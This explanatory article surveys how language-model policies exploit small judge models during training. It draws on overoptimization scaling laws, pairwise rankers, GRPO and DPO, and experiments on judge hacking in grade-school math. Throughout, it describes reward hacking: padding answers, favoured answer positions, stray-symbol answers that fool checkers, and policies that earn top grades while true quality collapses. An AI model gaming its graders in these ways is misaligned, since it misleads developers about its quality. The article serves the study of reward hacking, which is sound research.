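# How small judge models are exploited by the policies trained against them

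## Small judges and how a policy is trained against them

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of another language model. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check an essay or a piece of advice, and human graders are too slow and expensive to read every answer a model produces in training. Developers therefore use a judge to grade the answers, and they adjust the model being trained to raise its grades. That model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for any rule for choosing what to do next.

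A small judge is a model that needs little enough compute to grade every training sample. Small judges in published experiments range from a few million to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Like all judges, they make mistakes, and training treats a high grade given by mistake the same as one earned by a good answer. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means getting high grades through the judge's errors rather than through better answers. How much of it occurs depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how far training or selection pushes answers toward a high judge score.

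### Scoring one answer, comparing two

A pointwise judge takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, for example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to score each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. A pairwise ranker takes a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Either kind can be a general chat model with grading instructions in its prompt, or a model that only grades.

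The classic specialist is the reward model, which returns one number, r, for each answer. Its training data are pairs of answers in which a person picked one over the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula links the numbers to the choices:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. Only differences in r matter, since adding ten to every score changes no probability. The formula also cannot represent circular preferences, because if a outscores b and b outscores c, then a outscores c.

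A reward model of this type learns from pairs of answers, but it is a pointwise judge rather than a pairwise ranker, because after training it scores each answer alone.

### PairRM, a compact pairwise ranker

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-Blender* that scoring answers one by one works poorly when all of them are decent and the differences are slight. Their ranker joins the prompt, the first answer and the second answer into one input, with a marker before each, and feeds it to DeBERTa, a text encoder with 400 million parameters. Every word can influence how the encoder reads every other word, including words in the rival answer. The ranker outputs a score for each answer, and the gap between the scores expresses how confident it is that the first answer is better. Because each score depends on both answers, the same answer can get a different score beside a different rival.

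On answers from 11 chatbots, the ranker's ordering correlated with ChatGPT's at 0.47, against 0.41 for the best pointwise ranker that Jiang and colleagues tried. The lead is modest, and both scores measure agreement with another model.

PairRM is the version the same project later released for general use. According to LLM-Blender's model card, it has 0.4 billion parameters, was trained on six datasets of human preferences, and accepts up to 412 tokens per answer, roughly 300 words. Text past that limit presumably doesn't affect the score. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used PairRM as the only outside supervision for training policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, around twenty times its size. They turn PairRM's score gap s into a probability with the same curve as Bradley-Terry, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). But PairRM doesn't compute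 the gap from a separate score for each answer, so it can rank a over b, b over c, and c over a. Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage because human preferences can be circular too.

The usual evidence that a judge is good enough for such work is its static accuracy, meaning its agreement with reference labels on a fixed test set, with no policy trained against the judge. PairRM does well on this measure for its size. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, it matches human verdicts 59% of the time, according to its model card, compared with 34% for guessing and 64% for the GPT-4 of mid-2023. On another test set, it came within a point of a reward model with 13 billion parameters.

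Static accuracy averages over whatever answers the test set contains. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong or bad answers that the judge accepts, measures only the errors a policy can exploit. If a judge gets 98 of 100 test answers right but accepts the other two, which are bad answers stuffed with confident filler, its static accuracy is 98% but its false-positive rate on filler is 100%. If the policy learns to write only filler, the judge will be wrong every time.

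### Why the order of the answers matters

A pairwise ranker sees two answers in order, and many rankers favor one slot regardless of which answer is in it, a tendency called position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 judges the same MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins differed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one slot won about 69% of the time with Qwen. Static accuracy did little to reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B matched the human verdict on 81% of the pairs that people had not called a tie, compared with 85% for the best judge in the study.

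Norman and colleagues conclude that small, cheap judges have the most position bias, but their results fit that pattern only loosely. GPT-5.4-mini (0.013) had less position bias than the full GPT-5.4 (0.083), and Qwen 3 8B is the only judge in the study with a published size below 14 billion parameters. Other small models do look bad. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports how often a verdict failed to reverse when the answers swapped places, over 1,120 pairs. The figure was 44% for a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters and 76% for a Llama 3 model of 8 billion, compared with the 50% expected from random verdicts.

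*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) sorted pairs of answers by how far apart people had ranked them and found that small judges struggle mostly with pairs of similar quality. This is a problem for training, because all the answers to a prompt come from one policy, so close pairs should be common.

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) treats two conflicting verdicts as a tie. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, instead drop both answers from that training step. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the order of the answers when training their ranker and combine the scores from both orders when ranking. Swapping cancels a preference for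 one position, but not a preference for a trait of the answer itself, such as length, which is the same in either position.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to optimize against a judge requires no training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge ranks them, and the user receives only the top one. The PairRM model card gives an example with n = 10, and Wu and colleagues used n = 16. A pairwise ranker can find the top answer in n − 1 comparisons by comparing each new answer with the best so far and keeping the winner.

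Researchers often measure how far such a procedure has moved a policy by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over answers. With p as the new distribution and q as the starting one,

KL(p‖q) = the average of log(p(y) / q(y)) over answers y drawn from p.

The KL divergence from the starting policy is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy produces answers that used to be rare. Best-of-n can only return an answer that the starting policy wrote, so it cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as before. This limits the KL divergence to at most log n, or about 2.8 nats for n = 16, a limit that does not apply to training.

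### Reinforcement learning with group-normalized rewards

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers; Liu and colleagues used eight. The judge gives every answer a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

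normalized reward = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes every token in an answer with a positive result more likely and every token in one with a negative result less likely, with a cap on how much can change at once. Many versions also subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the policy before training. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it did not improve performance. The cycle repeats with new answers from the updated policy, up to 1,200 times in their runs. If one answer out of eight uses a trick and wins, the trick turns up more often in the next round.

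A pairwise ranker judges which of two answers is better but doesn't score them, so the algorithm has to turn its verdicts into rewards. Usually, the ranker compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won.

Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer says ten to twelve minutes and explains why. Another says only "eleven minutes." A third runs to four paragraphs with headings and recommends five minutes, which leaves the yolk runny. A fourth is about omelettes. The judge scores long, structured answers too highly, so it ranks the third answer first.

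| Answer | Wins | Reward | Normalized reward | Normalized reward from an accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded and wrong | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 | −0.45 |
| Correct, with reasons | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Correct, terse | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| About omelettes | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

The group mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.373, which gives the normalized values. The policy is pushed most strongly toward the padded answer. Because rewards within a group are relative, this judge also makes the terse correct answer less likely, when an accurate judge would have made it more likely. Any four answers that the judge puts in a strict order receive these same four values, no matter how much better the best is than the rest.

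The average reward in the example must be 1/2. Each comparison without a tie produces exactly one win, so four answers make six comparisons and six wins. Each win is worth 1/3, so the four rewards add up to 2. The average is also 1/2 for a group of any size at any stage of training. Even if every answer the policy writes is padded by step 500, some padded answers will beat others, and the mean win rate will still be 1/2. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that no change in the policy can raise the group's average win rate, yet GRPO keeps updating because it trains the policy to write answers that beat the others in their group.

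So the training reward cannot reveal drift, good or bad. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, warn that a curve of relative rewards does not reliably indicate convergence, and they use theirs only to check that the reward computation is working. Comparison with a fixed opponent does reveal movement. Liu and colleagues compared their policy's answers with those of GPT-4o, which stayed the same throughout, so a rising win rate meant that something had changed. If the training judge also decides those comparisons, a rising win rate shows only that this judge favors the policy's answers more often. Testing whether the answers are better requires a gold judge, a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality and never supplies the reward. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

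### Repeated rounds of preference training

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the scores and trains the policy on pairs of answers, each with a winner w and a loser l. It minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

where π(w) is the probability the policy gives to the winner, π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference policy, σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β sets how strongly the reference holds the policy back. The loss falls as the winner gains on the loser relative to the reference. Only the gap counts, and Wu and colleagues point out that the gap can widen because the loser became rarer while the winner hardly moved.

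Iterated DPO trains a policy in rounds, with a judge supplying the pairs for each round. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds as a baseline for their own method. Each round used about 20,000 new prompts, and the current policy wrote five answers to each. PairRM compared the five with one another and scored each by its average lead. The highest-scoring answer became the winner and the lowest the loser, and the other three were discarded. DPO then trained the policy on these pairs before the next round began.

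This method optimizes the policy against the judge in a few large steps, whereas GRPO uses hundreds of small ones. Because it pairs the best response with the worst, the two will also tend to differ in whatever trait most affects PairRM's score. If that trait is length, the policy learns to write longer responses.

### What grading costs

Training a policy against a judge takes many verdicts. Five answers make ten pairs, so one round of the procedure above needs 200,000 comparisons, or 400,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. When Liu and colleagues trained policies on judges that write out their reasoning, they gave the judge as much hardware as the policy, four machines with eight graphics processors each. Every sample also adds to the bill, and a small judge costs much less per token. In April 2026, Norman and colleagues paid $0.20 per million input tokens for Qwen 3 8B and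 $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 25 times as much.

Pairwise comparison takes more compute than pointwise scoring. A group of N answers needs N pointwise scores but N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. Eight answers therefore need 8 scores or 28 comparisons (56 in both orders), and sixteen need 16 scores or 120 comparisons (240 in both orders). Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one. Yang and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 72-billion-parameter judge (far too large to count as small), measured 11.5 hours for pointwise scoring and 88.6 hours for all 28 comparisons.

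Other schedules need fewer comparisons. Yang and colleagues run knockout tournaments, which need seven comparisons for eight answers. One tournament per prompt still took 59.7 hours, so the number of calls explains only part of the time. Longer inputs and waiting for earlier rounds to finish probably account for much of the rest. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) picks opponents for each answer as soon as that answer is complete, which keeps the number of comparisons proportional to the number of answers. Raw win rates would then depend on which opponents each answer faced, so it fits Bradley-Terry scores instead. Cao and colleagues split the group into random pairs and judge each pair in both orders. This takes eight calls for eight answers, the same as pointwise scoring, but each answer's preference reward then depends on its result against a single opponent.

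## Overoptimization: when the judge's score and true quality part

Overoptimization is the stage of training, or of best-of-n selection, at which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality, which had been improving, falls. It differs from two similar problems. Ordinary judge error, which static accuracy measures, exists whether or not a policy trains against the judge. Immediate exploitation happens during training, but true quality never improves.

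*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports overoptimization in clinical counseling and creative writing, where the reward model's score kept climbing while results on outside benchmarks eventually dropped. Liu and colleagues found something close to immediate exploitation when they used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, without fine-tuning, as a pointwise judge. The policies' scores from this judge rose quickly, but their gold judge scores improved only to a limited extent. A developer can get a better policy by stopping earlier when the problem is overoptimization, but under immediate exploitation no stopping point is better than not training against the judge at all.

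### The founding experiment

To locate the peak, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold judge. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons and kept the rest for testing. All of these judges, including the gold one, were pointwise. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small judge, using best-of-n and, separately, PPO, the reinforcement learning method that GRPO is based on, and tracked the gold score throughout.

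One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter judge scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, but a sentence about a tornado highest among 100. The judge's score rose from 0.23 for the first answer to 0.90 for the second, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averaging over many prompts gave smooth gold-score curves that rose and then fell.

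### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n the KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With R as the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, the formulas that fit best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly it then declines. Their values differ between the two methods and from judge to judge. Both formulas are empirical fits, and the second can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

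Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, true quality under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
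|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With coefficients like these, best-of-n achieves four fifths of the maximum gain with 16 samples, and at 60,000 samples the gain is still only 7% below the maximum. Losing the whole gain would require d = 5, or some 200 billion samples, so the sampling budget would run out long before best-of-n did serious damage.

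Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n can, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. In the experiment, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimization for both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the small judge's score, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

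### What moves the peak

Larger judges had a smaller β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every judge size, so a larger judge helped only by lowering β. Small changes in β matter a lot in reinforcement learning because the formula for the peak has β inside an exponential. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.40 to 0.36 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 5.9, or from 20 to 35 nats of KL.

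More training data for the judge also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one pass, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two judges with equal loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of size, but found only weak evidence for this.

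"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against a 12-million-parameter judge. The larger policy gained less, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was nearly the same. This was a surprise, because one would expect a more capable policy to find a judge's errors sooner. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave similar results. Two policy sizes are limited evidence for a general rule, however.

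Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found by contrast that quality peaked earlier for larger policies. They trained policies of four sizes against a pairwise judge with 4 billion parameters that reasons before its verdict. Quality peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. This doesn't quite contradict the older result, because Raychev and colleagues located the peaks in training steps and Gao and colleagues in KL. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning, larger policies simply reached higher quality.

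### Why quality lags and why it falls

The underlying idea is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which splits the law into four effects, and connect two of them to the two coefficients.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of plain noise. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow a normal distribution. Then, for an answer with a given score,

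expected quality above average = (score above average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and the judge's error have equal variance, then on average half of any gain in score reflects better quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point comes from the judge's error. If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain reflects better quality, on average.

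That fraction stays above zero however noisy the judge is, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Noise of this kind makes quality rise more slowly than the score, which lowers α, but it can't make quality fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that when quality is normally distributed, no policy can gain more than √(2 KL) standard deviations, which is 1.41d. If the judge's error varies as much as quality does, a policy trained against it would gain about 1.0d from the same KL, which matches the value of α in the table above.

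A fall in true quality needs another explanation, which Gao and colleagues think is mostly extremal Goodhart. Suppose that longer answers were better in the judge's training pairs because they explained more, so the judge learned to score longer answers higher. Optimization then pushes the policy toward answers longer than any in the training data, where the extra length is padding, but the judge still rewards it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same account in general terms, saying that strong optimization moves the policy into regions that the judge's training data barely covered. If this explanation is right, β measures how badly a judge extrapolates, and its decline with judge size means that larger judges are more robust. This is an interpretation of the curves, since no experiment in Gao and colleagues' study isolated the cause.

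Selecting for higher judge scores can lower true quality even when the judge's errors are unbiased, if the size of those errors depends on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a judge that is right on average at every level of quality, where quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers within one standard deviation of the mean it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only answers that score above 1 yields an average quality of about 0.74. Keeping only those that score above 3 yields about 0.34, because middling answers with large positive errors far outnumber answers whose quality is actually above 3.

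The other two effects in the taxonomy matter less for these curves. In causal Goodhart, a trait correlates with quality only because both have a common cause. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. On a graph, this effect would look much like noise. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might break down for models that could.

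### What a KL penalty can do

The standard precaution is the KL penalty. With it, training maximizes

average judge score − λ · KL(policy‖reference)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. If the judge is reliable near the reference policy, staying near it should be safe.

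In Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the judge and the policy each had 1.2 billion parameters, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, regardless of the penalty coefficient λ. A higher penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, as stopping training sooner would. At equal KL, the penalty raised the small judge's score, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

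The part about the training score has some later support. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, rewarded for matching the answer key on math problems, reached the same training reward at a lower KL when the penalty was stronger. An answer key is harder to fool than a small judge, so more reward per nat of KL is a good sign in that setting, but with a small judge it may only mean that the policy exploits the judge more for the same KL.

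Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter pointwise judge, with penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy exploited the judge at every setting.

A penalty can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training against a checker that accepts some answers it should reject. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the policy's exploitation of the checker. A strong penalty pulled the policy back toward its starting mix of honest and exploitative answers, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Raychev and colleagues varied the DPO parameter that holds a policy near its reference, using a pairwise judge that gave verdicts without reasoning. The loosest value produced the highest gold rating and the tightest the lowest. Those policies were presumably still on the rising part of the curve, where restricting the policy only lowers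 quality.

Kwa and colleagues model the judge's score as true quality plus error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in quality.

A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the starting policy by rarely giving answers that the judge enormously overrates. Suppose the chance that the starting policy writes an answer scoring above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average score and increases the KL divergence from the starting policy by about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least about 10, but increases the divergence by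 only 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, a light tail, either change would increase the divergence by about 10 nats. A KL penalty alone can't rule out this kind of policy when the tail is heavy, because the policy hardly differs from the starting one.

There are reasons not to expect this problem with today's judges. Kwa and colleagues examined pointwise reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the 7-billion-parameter model would score very highly. A policy that produced the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have gained only 0.03 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. Bounded scores, such as a 0-to-9 grade or a pairwise ranker's win rate, prevent the problem altogether.

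Bounding the judge's score doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. Liu and colleagues' judges gave grades from 0 to 9, and the policies still exploited them. Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed error is safe if it is also independent of quality. They leave open whether weaker conditions would be enough, but they think quality fell in Gao and colleagues' study because the judges' errors depended on quality. In practice, the penalty seems able to stop a policy before or near the point where true quality peaks, but finding that point requires a measure other than the judge's score.

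### Whether the laws hold for newer models

The rise and fall in gold scores has reappeared with models from 2024 and later. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against pointwise judges that graded without reasoning. Most policies eventually earned the maximum grade of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. Policies also severely exploited a pairwise judge of 8 billion parameters that did not reason.

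Raychev and colleagues recorded perhaps the clearest case with a pairwise judge. The policy and the training judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the gold judge had 32 billion. The training judge reasoned before each verdict. Elo ratings were computed from wins and losses, as in chess. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 according to the training judge and fell from 803 to 501 according to the gold judge. The two judges' ratings are on different scales, so only the directions of change can be compared.

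The exact formulas are less certain. Raychev and colleagues declined to fit a law in KL because their KL records had been smoothed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as best-of-n selection gets stronger, which supports the general shape. The proof also allows quality to fall first and rise later.

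Aouad and colleagues ran the closest modern counterpart to the original experiment. They used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and trained small pointwise judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy. The highest gold score achieved with each judge grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest judge. Gao and colleagues had been unable to establish how this score depends on the amount of data. The growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The theory Aouad and colleagues developed also suggests letting the KL budget grow with log M, because a policy that moves further than the data can support risks overoptimization.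 They tested only selection and an idealized form of KL-penalized training, and left actual policy training to future work.

All of these experiments use a model as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that the small judge and the gold judge may share errors because both are reward models. Their riddle illustrates the first problem. At n = 30,000 the winning answer was a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in, and the gold judge scored it 0.55, above the sponge. Four years later, Liu and colleagues found that some of their policies had learned to write answers that the gold judge also overrated, even though it had never supplied the reward. A falling gold score is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, but the score may rise only because the policy has found errors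 common to both judges.

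## What makes a judge weak: size, accuracy and the gap to the policy

A judge may be called weak because it has few parameters, has low static accuracy, or is less capable than the policy it grades. These weaknesses usually occur together, but each suggests a different remedy. If how badly a policy exploits its judge depends mainly on the judge's size, developers should use the largest judge they can run. If it depends mainly on accuracy, a small judge with better training might be enough. If it depends mainly on the gap in capability, any fixed judge will fail once the policy becomes sufficiently more capable than the judge.

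Most experiments on this question used pointwise judges, and the judges below are pointwise unless the text says otherwise.

### Larger judges hold out longer

Liu and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of judge size. Their judges were Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained on about 164,000 examples graded by the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, whose standard the policies would also have to meet. The judges in this test gave scores without writing out any reasoning. The three policies trained against them were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 4B.

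The severe exploitation described earlier occurred in every policy, whatever the size of the judge. With larger judges, the gold score generally reached a higher peak and began to decline later. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with much smaller reward models. The 14-billion-parameter judge was exploited even though it was larger than all three policies and 3.5 times the size of the smallest.

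A larger judge therefore delays exploitation and somewhat improves quality, provided that the developer stops training near the peak. Neither the KL penalty nor rubrics stopped the policy from exploiting the 14-billion-parameter judge. The rubrics, written by gpt-oss-120b, listed what a good answer to each prompt should contain.

### What high static accuracy misses

These judges did well on the usual test, agreement with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues measured it on 738 examples using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.73 to 87.82, and rubrics raised it further, to 89.72. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring agreed slightly less, at 85.94, yet policies trained against it kept gaining gold score, using tricks that also fooled the gold judge. Ranking the judges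 by agreement would not have predicted this difference.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in mathematics, where the judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. A program checked each answer first, and a small model rechecked those the program rejected. When the small model had 1.5 billion parameters and no special training, the 7-billion-parameter policy's best average across six math benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 when the program was the only checker.

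They then fine-tuned that checker on the task. On a fixed test set, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers that it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The policy trained with the improved checker reached only 55.6. Huang and colleagues report that policies exploited some fine-tuned checkers more readily than models that had not been fine-tuned, even though the fine-tuned checkers were more accurate. The policy found unusual wrong answers, such as ones made of stray symbols, that the test set hardly covered. Fine-tuning had not made the checker more lenient toward ordinary wrong answers, since its precision on the test set had improved.

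*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs, drawn from some distribution, that it ranks the same way as the true reward. Accuracy therefore depends on that distribution as well as on the judge. A benchmark draws its pairs from many models, but in training the judge grades only the current policy's answers. When those differ substantially from the benchmark's answers, the benchmark accuracy may be misleading. Liu and colleagues' judges, for instance, had learned only from answers by other models.

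If this is right, static accuracy should predict results better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, because best-of-n only returns answers that the starting policy wrote. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model benchmark, fits this expectation. Its scores strongly predicted how well reward models did at best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage, which no accuracy score for the judge alone can measure.

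None of this makes accuracy irrelevant. It suggests measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers, and counting the errors a policy can exploit.

### Twelve pairings on grade-school math

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this before training began. The experiment paired two policies, Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 of the 16 possible pairings. Each judge received a word problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. It output yes or no on whether the solution's final answer was correct, and its confidence in "yes" became the reward for GRPO. Training used no KL penalty.

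The choice of judge made a large difference for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the acceptance rate for the policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 0.68 to 1.00 within 150 steps, while their accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the acceptance rate rose from 0.47 to 0.58 and accuracy stayed at 0.33.

Acceptance rates mix right and wrong answers, and some judges are more lenient than others from the start. To compare them, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and then tracked its false-positive rate, FPR. With FPR₀ as the rate before training, the fooled fraction is

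h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The denominator is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected at the start, and h is the fraction of that share that the policy has since got the judge to accept. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so h = 0.31/0.84 = 0.37. For the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 0.45 to 0.99, so h = 0.54/0.55 = 0.98.

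Wang measured each judge's discrimination by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The table covers the seven judges paired with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The fooled fraction is the average over steps 101 to 150. Accuracy is the policy's accuracy at step 150, which started at 0.33.

| Judge | AUC before training | Fooled fraction | Policy accuracy |
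|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size is a poor predictor. The fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and was lower for those with higher AUC. Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The relationship is loose, however. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B had almost the same AUC, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge noticeably more.

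In all 12 pairings, the policy exploited the judge immediately, and its average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04. To check whether the training recipe could improve these policies at all, Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 0.054 in accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which is within the margin of error, so its flat accuracy under a judge is little evidence that the judge was at fault. The recipe alone doesn't explain the collapse to 0.09, though, because it left accuracy at 0.32 when correct answers were rewarded.

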